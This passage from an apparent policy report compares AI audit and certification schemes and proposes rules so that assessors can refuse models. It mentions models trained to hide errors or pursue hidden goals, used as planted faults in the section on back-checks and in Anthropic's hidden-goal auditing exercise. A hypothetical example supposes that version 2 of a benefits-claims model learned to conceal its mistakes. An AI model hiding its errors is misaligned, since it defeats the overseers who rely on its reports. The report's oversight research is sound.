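The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" and found that 75% of calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline were misrouted, according to Braidwood (2026), who runs an AI compliance company. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. This suggests that many of the missing audits were violations.

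### What researchers mean by an "AI audit"

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but researchers have not agreed on many for AI. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. Such an audit might cover one AI model that summarizes a patient's records and another that uses the summary to predict the patient's risk. Each model could pass its own test, but the combination could still fail if the summary leaves out something the second model needs.

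At most two of the 58 documents (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and most of the audits had no independent outside auditor. The documents described more than 28 approaches for assessing 33 different qualities. Some audits presented as covering a whole system measured only the model's accuracy.

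The review probably makes the field look less mature than it is, because Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, before most of the schemes described here existed, and excluded the standards themselves. But it identifies a gap in those schemes. FedRAMP examines the cloud service and METR tests the model, but an agency that connects the model to its own records may be the only party able to examine the combined system.

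### The case for modest schemes

Defenders of these schemes argue that a strict scheme needs more experienced assessors and agreed methods than now exist. They say a modest scheme gives assessors work, lets them learn what evidence to ask for, and gets developers used to being assessed by outsiders. If a government demanded deep assessments now, it might get shallow ones labelled as deep, or delay useful products while developers waited for a few qualified firms. Brundage and colleagues support part of this argument in their proposals for AI audits, where they judge the two highest levels of assurance infeasible at present.

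In a statement published by Fathom, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield describes a division of labour in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed experts check whether companies achieve them. Recent state laws show that modest rules can lead to stricter ones. Illinois built on the disclosure rules of California and New York by adding the audits those states had left out.

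Gujarat's pollution audits partly support the defenders, since the state could use existing auditors when it introduced stricter rules. But it took almost two decades to introduce them, and by then many auditors were used to producing cheap, false reports. Auditors can learn bad habits as well as good ones under a modest scheme, and companies that benefit from it have a reason to oppose anything stricter.

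### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who picks and pays | Access the rules guarantee | If the verdict is undetermined | Can use begin first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP certificate | Security of the cloud service | Provider | Technical inspection of security measures | Assessor records it and FedRAMP decides | Yes, some products spread under pilot certificates |
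| EU notified body | Some high-risk systems, mainly biometric | Producer | Documents and data, and the model if necessary | No certificate | No, except for systems on sale before the rules apply |
| EU code of practice | Severe risks from the most capable models | Developer | "Adequate" access | Developer decides, allowing for uncertainty | Yes, release needs no approval |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nothing, as neither law requires an assessor | No one | None | Developer decides | Yes |
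| Illinois audit | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" | No rule | Yes |
| California SB 813 | AI risks, if a company volunteers | Company | None | No rule | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Company | Staff and records within the chosen scope | No certificate | Yes |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its safeguards | Company | Whatever the company agrees to | Insurer can charge more or decline | Yes |
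| New York City Local Law 144 | Differences in selection rates between groups | Employer or software vendor | None | No rule, and no passing score | No, but enforcement is weak |

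## Rules that would keep AI assessments able to say no

When an assessor cannot tell whether a frontier AI model is safe, most existing schemes either have no rule for what to do or leave the decision to the developer. The rules below assume a certifier with the power to refuse a model, and no current scheme for frontier models has one. Some bind the certifier's decision, and others govern the assessor. Much of the evidence for them comes from older fields such as accounting and pollution control.

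### A deadline for access

A certifier can reduce opacity by listing the evidence it needs and setting a date after which an incomplete application fails. For a frontier model, the list might include training records, incident reports, staff interviews and a version of the model without its safeguards. A developer that thought a request unreasonable could appeal to an arbitrator, who would have to rule within, say, ten days.

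A dispute over Chinese accounting firms provides some evidence that deadlines work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities refused to let it inspect audits of Chinese companies (Orrick, 2022). Under a US law passed in December 2020, these companies faced removal from American exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors for three years. The limit is now two years (Fried and Groswald Ozery, 2024).

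Two years after the law passed, the PCAOB announced complete access for the first time. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credits the law. The PCAOB has an interest in praising its own powers, but the timing supports its account. The PCAOB then found unacceptable deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed in China and Hong Kong, according to Compliance Week's *All Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act articles*. The sample is small, but it suggests investors had good reason to worry about the audits nobody could inspect.

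The law also left officials little room to back down. According to *Beyond Compliance* (2025), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, must prohibit trading once the deadline passes. If a certifier could extend the deadline whenever a refusal looked painful, its threat to refuse would be weaker.

The best objection to deep access is that secrets may leak. A developer cannot get back stolen model weights, and an assessor who has read a rival company's training records cannot forget them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, with only a few people seeing the most sensitive material. Software can also let outsiders run tests without seeing the model. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

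These precautions would reduce the risk without removing it, but other industries accept similar risks. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit schemes in fields from nursing homes to greenhouse gases and found that outside auditors always had access to confidential information. They considered poor access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. One audit of the hiring software company HireVue, for example, reviewed the documentation for a single assessment and did not independently test the company's data or models.

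### Limits on use before the verdict

A deadline has little force if the developer can sell the model freely before it passes. The certifier could restrict an unassessed model to a small number of trial users and keep it out of work where a failure would be hard to reverse. Fewer people would then come to depend on the model, so refusing it would disrupt few of them.

Requiring review before sale has a precedent, since the FDA reviews many medical devices before hospitals can buy them. But nobody appears to have compared similar AI models with and without such a requirement. The main argument for it is that a certifier finds it harder to refuse a product once people rely on it.

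The main drawback is delay. If a developer replaces its model after six months, a two-month review takes up a third of the model's useful life. Users go without a sound model during that time, and a rival outside the scheme may take the market. Assessors could shorten the wait by starting during training, and the certifier should have a deadline. If the certifier missed it, the trial could continue, but the model should not get full approval by default, because that could reward developers for slowing the review.

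Limits work poorly for models that anyone can download. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot restrict the model to trial users, so the certifier would have to decide before release.

### The auditor's disclaimer of opinion

Accountants already have a formal way to say that they could not reach a verdict. Under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an auditor of a listed company's accounts can reach four results:

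| Opinion | What the auditor states |
|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts present the company's finances fairly |
| Qualified | They do so except for a particular matter |
| Adverse | They do not present its finances fairly |
| Disclaimer | The auditor does not express an opinion |

The rules stop auditors from using a disclaimer as a polite way to fail a client. An auditor who believes the accounts are materially wrong must say so in a qualified or adverse opinion. The rules also stop a company from making a disclaimer look like partial approval. The auditor must give all the substantive reasons for the disclaimer but should not list the checks they carried out, because the list might "overshadow the disclaimer". For the same reason, the auditor may not approve individual items in the accounts while disclaiming an opinion on the whole.

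If the company significantly restricts the audit, the auditor should ordinarily decline to give an opinion. The auditor may also decline if the company did not keep evidence it once had. An AI certifier that copied this approach would not need to find out whether a developer was hiding its training records or had lost them, since either would prevent a clean verdict.

An AI assessor could accept a developer's honest statement that no known method can rule out some hidden behaviour, but should not accept a gap that the developer could fill. Similarly, an accountant cannot know how a pending lawsuit will end, but can still approve the accounts if the available evidence supports the company's description of the uncertainty.

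Brundage and colleagues recommend a harsher response to unjustified refusals to share evidence, with auditors drawing "adverse inferences". They cite the auditing standard AS 3105 as a precedent, but it tells the auditor to withhold an opinion, which is milder than inferring that the hidden evidence is bad. The milder rule is probably enough for an AI model, provided that a model with an undetermined verdict is refused approval.

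#### What a disclaimer costs a listed company

A listed company has to file audited accounts. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), an auditor's disclaimer does not count as an audit opinion, whatever the reason for it. SEC staff treat an annual report with a disclaimer as seriously deficient and late. The company may then be unable to use a short form for selling new securities, or another form for issuing shares to employees.

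An adverse opinion also makes the filing deficient, so a company gains little by withholding records that would reveal bad accounts. An AI scheme would likewise need to make an "undetermined" verdict as bad for the developer as an "unsafe" one.

The Pentagon shows what can happen when an undetermined verdict has weaker consequences. Its inspector general issued a disclaimer for the 2025 fiscal year because the department could not supply enough reliable evidence for its accounts (DoW OIG, 2026). It was the eighth disclaimer in eight annual audits (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The department failed again in November 2026, while the administration was asking Congress for a record $1.5 trillion in defence spending (The Straits Times, *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*, 2026).

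The Pentagon is an extreme case of dependence, because Congress could not realistically close the armed forces over failed audits. Failing repeatedly in public may still have done some good. In 2026, 14 of the Pentagon's 25 separately audited units passed, up from 11 a year earlier, and Congress has set a deadline for the whole department to pass in the fiscal year that begins in October 2027.

Regulators can also soften the consequences for private-sector companies. In 2005, Nasdaq relaxed its stance on companies whose auditors had disclaimed an opinion on their internal financial controls, though only for that year, according to Posner, a lawyer at Cooley.

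#### Using the verdict for AI

An AI assessor's undetermined verdict should appear in the first line of a public report, followed by the reasons. Raji and colleagues propose a database of audit results, with summaries available to the public or to vetted readers. Publishing results would help relying parties, who often see only that a product was approved. It would cost little compared with the assessment, although somebody would have to settle disputes over redactions.

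The best objection to refusing systems that evaluators cannot vouch for is that certifiers might have to refuse every frontier model, because nobody can fully explain how any of them works. Buyers would learn nothing from a verdict that every model received. Certifiers could avoid this by asking narrower questions, such as whether the developer's safeguards withstand a month of expert attack. But developers might then collect certificates on easy questions and advertise them as proof of safety. Certifiers should therefore choose the questions themselves, and refuse the whole application if they cannot answer an essential one.

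### Expiry when the model changes

If a certificate still applies after the developer retrains a model or gives it new tools, users are relying on an approval of a different system. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate name the model version, its safeguards and how people can use it. A material change to any of these would suspend or downgrade the certificate until somebody reviewed the change.

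They point to similar rules in aviation and information security but offer no comparison showing that expiry prevents harm. They also acknowledge that AI researchers do not agree on how large a change should trigger a new review.

That is a serious difficulty because developers change models often. By one loose estimate, a basic assessment costs $300,000 to $600,000, so a developer that bought one for every monthly update would spend $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year. The cost and delay might lead it to put off an update that fixed a dangerous fault.

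A certifier could do a full review only when a developer retrains a system, gives it new tools or weakens its safeguards, and run a fixed set of automatic tests after smaller changes. Developers could release urgent security fixes immediately and have an assessor check them afterwards. The automatic tests should compare each update with the version an assessor last reviewed in full, so that small losses cannot build up unnoticed.

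### A rehearsed way out

Users could prepare for a certifier's refusal by testing a replacement. An agency that used an AI model to sort benefit claims might run a week's claims through another company's model every year and record what failed. It would learn how long switching would take and which staff would need retraining, and the certifier could use those findings to judge how disruptive a refusal would be.

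Nobody appears to have tested whether such rehearsals make certifiers more willing to refuse AI models. The argument for them is that refusing a model is easier when replacing it is less disruptive. The agency would have to pay for a second supplier and for staff time, and the replacement might share the first model's faults, especially if both companies used similar training methods. A rehearsal can also become a formality if the agency tests the replacement only on its easiest work. For critical uses, an older method that staff can still operate may be safer than a second model.

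### Assigning and paying the assessor

If the certifier assigns assessors, a developer cannot look for a lenient one. The certifier could keep a list of qualified teams, exclude those with conflicts of interest and choose at random among the rest. In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution far more accurately under reforms that included random assignment and payment from a central fund. Raji and colleagues also cite studies finding that car owners who choose their own inspectors tend to choose lenient ones.

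How long an assessor should keep the same client is less clear. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. But auditors also need time to learn how a company works, and the evidence on compulsory rotation is mixed. Two or three years with the same AI developer might be a reasonable compromise.

Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they do not think this goes far enough. They wanted progress on other payment methods by the end of 2026. Some accounting rules treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each, exceeding both limits.

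Every large developer would pay a levy into a pool, and the certifier would use it to pay assessors fixed fees, so developers would not pay their assessors directly. But a pool is not enough if developers still choose who can test their models. METR takes no payment from AI companies, yet it needs their invitations to test unreleased models.

Critics of compulsory audits worry that the cost would protect large companies from new competitors. A $1 million assessment would take 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue if it earned $500 million, but 10% if it earned $10 million. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that American listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A levy based on revenue would ease the burden on small developers, as would exempting them unless their models were unusually capable. The levy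 would not help a small company that could not afford to wait for a verdict.

The strongest objection to assigning evaluators is that too few teams are qualified. If only three firms qualify, a lottery adds little randomness, and one of the three may already have advised the developer.

### Back-checks and planted faults

In a back-check of an AI assessment, a second team would get the same access and repeat part of the work. Fully repeating one assessment in five would add about 20% to the total cost. Back-checks would expose invented results and careless work, but two honest teams might also disagree, so the certifier should find out how often good assessors disagree before it punishes anyone for a mismatch.

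Planted faults avoid part of this problem because the certifier already knows which models are faulty. It could train a model to conceal errors or pursue a hidden goal, mix it with ordinary models, and send them all to assessors who don't know which is which. The ordinary models are necessary because an assessor that failed everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Such tests would also help detect rubber-stamping by showing how often a scheme approves models it should refuse.

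Researchers exposed weak security scanners by testing them on an online shop built with deliberate flaws. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on AI by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. Four teams are too few to show how much the access mattered, but the result supports giving assessors more than chat access to a model.

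A reliable score requires many tests. If an assessor finds eight of ten planted faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Ten basic assessments would cost $3 million to $6 million at Brundage and colleagues' prices, so the certifier would probably use shorter exercises. The best objection to planting faults is that they may not resemble natural ones. An assessor could learn to find the kinds of fault that certifiers like to plant and miss the rest.

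### A supervisor for assessors

Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Its inspectors examine a sample of each firm's audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They visit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

The PCAOB can fine an audit firm or revoke its registration. According to the SEC, a company generally needs a new audit before it can reuse accounts checked by a firm that has lost its registration, so companies have a reason to care who audits them. The PCAOB also publishes its inspection reports, but it withholds criticisms of a firm's quality controls unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. In September 2026 it released such criticisms from two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026).

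Inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from nearly half the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Among audits of brokerage firms, the share was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The auditors had not done enough to support their opinions or had broken other standards, though the accounts may still have been correct. A certifier for AI would want to know whether its assessors had failed in the same ways.

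Some research suggests that inspections improve audits. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, and another in which inspections drove weaker firms out of the market. The uninspected auditors in the first study typically worked for foreign companies, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The latest results are harder to interpret. The four largest accounting firms had serious deficiencies in 26% of inspected audits in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Two smaller national firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34% and 33% in 2025, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026).

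CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the last drop in the deficiency rate was too large to be chance and suspiciously large for genuine improvement. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and the House of Representatives had voted to abolish it. By its own account, the article is speculation about a confidential process. Better audits and weaker inspections would both lower the deficiency rate, so the rate alone cannot show which occurred.

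Brundage and colleagues propose a similar supervisor for AI assessors, a non-profit that could pay more than the government does and whose standards governments would approve. It would repeat some audits and could revoke an assessor's accreditation. To make capture harder, they suggest that several governments appoint its board and that many board members come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The PCAOB's recent history is the best objection to this plan, because a supervisor depends on politicians who may later want it to be more lenient. Diverse funding and planted-fault tests that outsiders could repeat would help.

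### Reporting disagreement

An assessor's staff may disagree with the report their firm sends to the certifier, and a developer's employees may know of records that nobody showed the assessor. Both need a way to tell the certifier without losing their jobs. The certifier could require every application to include any signed dissent from the assessment team, and it could reply in writing before deciding. Unlike FedRAMP's private conversations with assessors, the dissent and reply would leave a record for the agencies that relied on the result.

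A developer's employees could report to the supervisor through a confidential channel. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels and, for the most demanding audits, rewards for employees who reveal hidden computing work. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. This is some evidence that tips are useful, but it falls far short of showing that protected reports would improve AI assessments.

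Companies could fairly object that an employee might use such a channel to pass on trade secrets or pursue a grudge. The supervisor would need staff to check reports, and the protection should cover disclosures to the supervisor but not to competitors. A clear rule would also help employees who now have to guess what they may tell an outside assessor.

### Liability

Making assessors pay for the harm caused by careless approvals would give them a reason to be strict, but the harm from a frontier model could far exceed what a small assessor owns. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors might respond by refusing to examine the riskiest models, which are the ones the public most needs examined. An assessor may also fear a lawsuit from a developer whose share price falls after an honest but unfavorable report.

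They recommend legal protection for assessors who act in good faith and follow established practice, written so that the developer and the assessor cannot both avoid responsibility. One way would be to hold assessors liable for knowingly or recklessly false reports, but not for honestly missing a fault. The developer would remain responsible for its model in either case.

Liability has a mixed record in accounting. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts, which overstated profits by $1.5 billion, even though investors could sue it. Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client seems to have mattered more. The threat of a lawsuit years later is probably a weak substitute for removing the client's power over the assessor.

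### Enough experts

All of these rules depend on people who can carry them out. In one study that Raji and colleagues describe, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomized trial then found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. AI assessors may need this help even more, because their job is barely defined. More than half of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed on audits of whole AI systems did not specify the auditor's role.

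AI companies can pay experts more than most assessors can, and many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly but let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor. They also suggest training academics, including graduate students, to do audits part-time.

Strict qualifications could make the shortage of assessors worse. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence that government licensing improves the quality of professional work, and substantial evidence that it reduces the number of professionals. They prefer accreditation by a professional body. The certifier also needs its own experts, or it will have to accept whatever the assessors tell it.

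### An example: withheld training records

Suppose 50 agencies use an AI model to summarize benefit claims, and a certifier has approved version 1. The developer then trains version 2, rewarding it for handling claims quickly. An assessor wants the training records to check whether the rewards also taught the model to hide its mistakes, but the developer says the records are trade secrets.

Under a weak scheme, the certificate covers "the product", so the developer moves all 50 agencies to version 2 at once. The assessor it hires gets ordinary access to the model, runs 5,000 test claims, sees no concealment and reports in June that it found no evidence of a serious problem. The report mentions the missing records in a section on limitations. By then the agencies have rebuilt their work around version 2, and the certifier approves it on condition that the developer provide more documentation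 "in a timely manner". Everyone stops asking about version 2 when version 3 arrives in November.

Under a strong scheme, the certificate covers only version 1. Forty-eight agencies keep using version 1 while two test version 2 on claims that staff have already decided. The certifier assigns an assessor, paid from the pool, and asks for the records by May 10. An arbitrator agrees that the records are sensitive but orders the developer to show them to the assessor in a secure room.

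If the developer complies, the assessor might find that the rewards penalized the model for admitting uncertainty. It could then design tests for that fault, which testing on 5,000 ordinary claims might never reveal. Or it might find nothing worrying, and the certifier could approve version 2 on much better evidence. If the developer refuses, the assessor reports "undetermined" on May 10 and the certifier must reject the application. The two trial agencies then stop their tests, and all 50 agencies keep using version 1.

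The schemes first diverge in March, when the weak one allows version 2 to spread and the strong one holds it back. By the time the certifier decides, refusing version 2 would disrupt 50 agencies under the weak scheme, while under the strong one the agencies would only go without its improvements. The assessors may have the same doubts in both cases, but those doubts determine the verdict only under the strong scheme.

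The strong scheme could still make the wrong choice. If version 2 is sound and the developer is only protecting its secrets, the agencies lose a better product. The developer might also pressure the certifier by withdrawing version 1. The scheme would have to require the developer to keep the approved version running for, say, a year, while agencies used the replacement they had rehearsed with.

A model that was already in wide use before the scheme began would be harder to deal with. The certifier could bar new users and give existing ones a fixed period to stop using it, but it would face much the same pressure as FedRAMP did over GCC High.

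### Which rules depend on others, and which have evidence

Raji and colleagues note that access may help only if the auditor is also independent, since an assessor who wants to please the developer can ignore the findings. Some of the other features also depend on each other. The table ranks the features by the strength of the evidence that they work, not by importance.

| Rank | Feature | Cause it addresses | Best evidence | What it needs to work |
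|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third-party assignment, pooled payment and back-checks | Assessors paid by the assessed | Randomized trial of the package, in pollution audits | Enough qualified assessors |
| 2 | Trained expert staff | Opacity | Randomized trial of training and peer review, in food inspections | Stable funding |
| 3 | Supervisor of assessors | Assessors paid by the assessed, reliance on earlier approvals | Studies of accounting firms, with a disputed recent record | Expert staff and political independence |
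| 4 | Access deadline | Opacity | One before-and-after case, in China | Limits on use and a certain penalty |
| 5 | Planted-fault tests | Assessors paid by the assessed | Small exercises that exposed weak assessors | A supervisor to run them |
| 6 | Published "undetermined" verdict | Opacity, reliance on earlier approvals | Long use in accounting, without a controlled comparison | A rule that it leads to refusal |
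| 7 | Limits on use before the verdict | Dependence | Long use for medical devices, without a controlled comparison | A prompt certifier |
| 8 | Expiry when the model changes | Approval by similarity, reliance on earlier approvals, unenforced conditions | Similar rules in aviation and information security | Monitoring of changes |
| 9 | Protected reporting | Opacity, assessors paid by the assessed | Indirect evidence that complaints predict problems | A supervisor that investigates |
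| 10 | Liability for false reports | Assessors paid by the assessed | Mostly argument | Assessors with money or insurance |
| 11 | Rehearsed exit plan | Dependence | Argument only | A workable replacement |

Researchers have tested only the first two rules in randomized trials, and neither trial involved AI. The Gujarat trial tested its reforms only together. The order of the rules after the first four is a judgment, because long use shows that a rule is practical but not that it prevents harm.

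The best-tested features mostly improve what assessors report. They would not have been enough in the case of GCC High, which FedRAMP approved despite its own reviewers' doubts. A rule requiring refusal in response to those doubts would have changed the outcome, if officials had been willing to apply it to a product that agencies already used. Limits on use would have made it easier to apply the rule, although the evidence for such limits is weaker.
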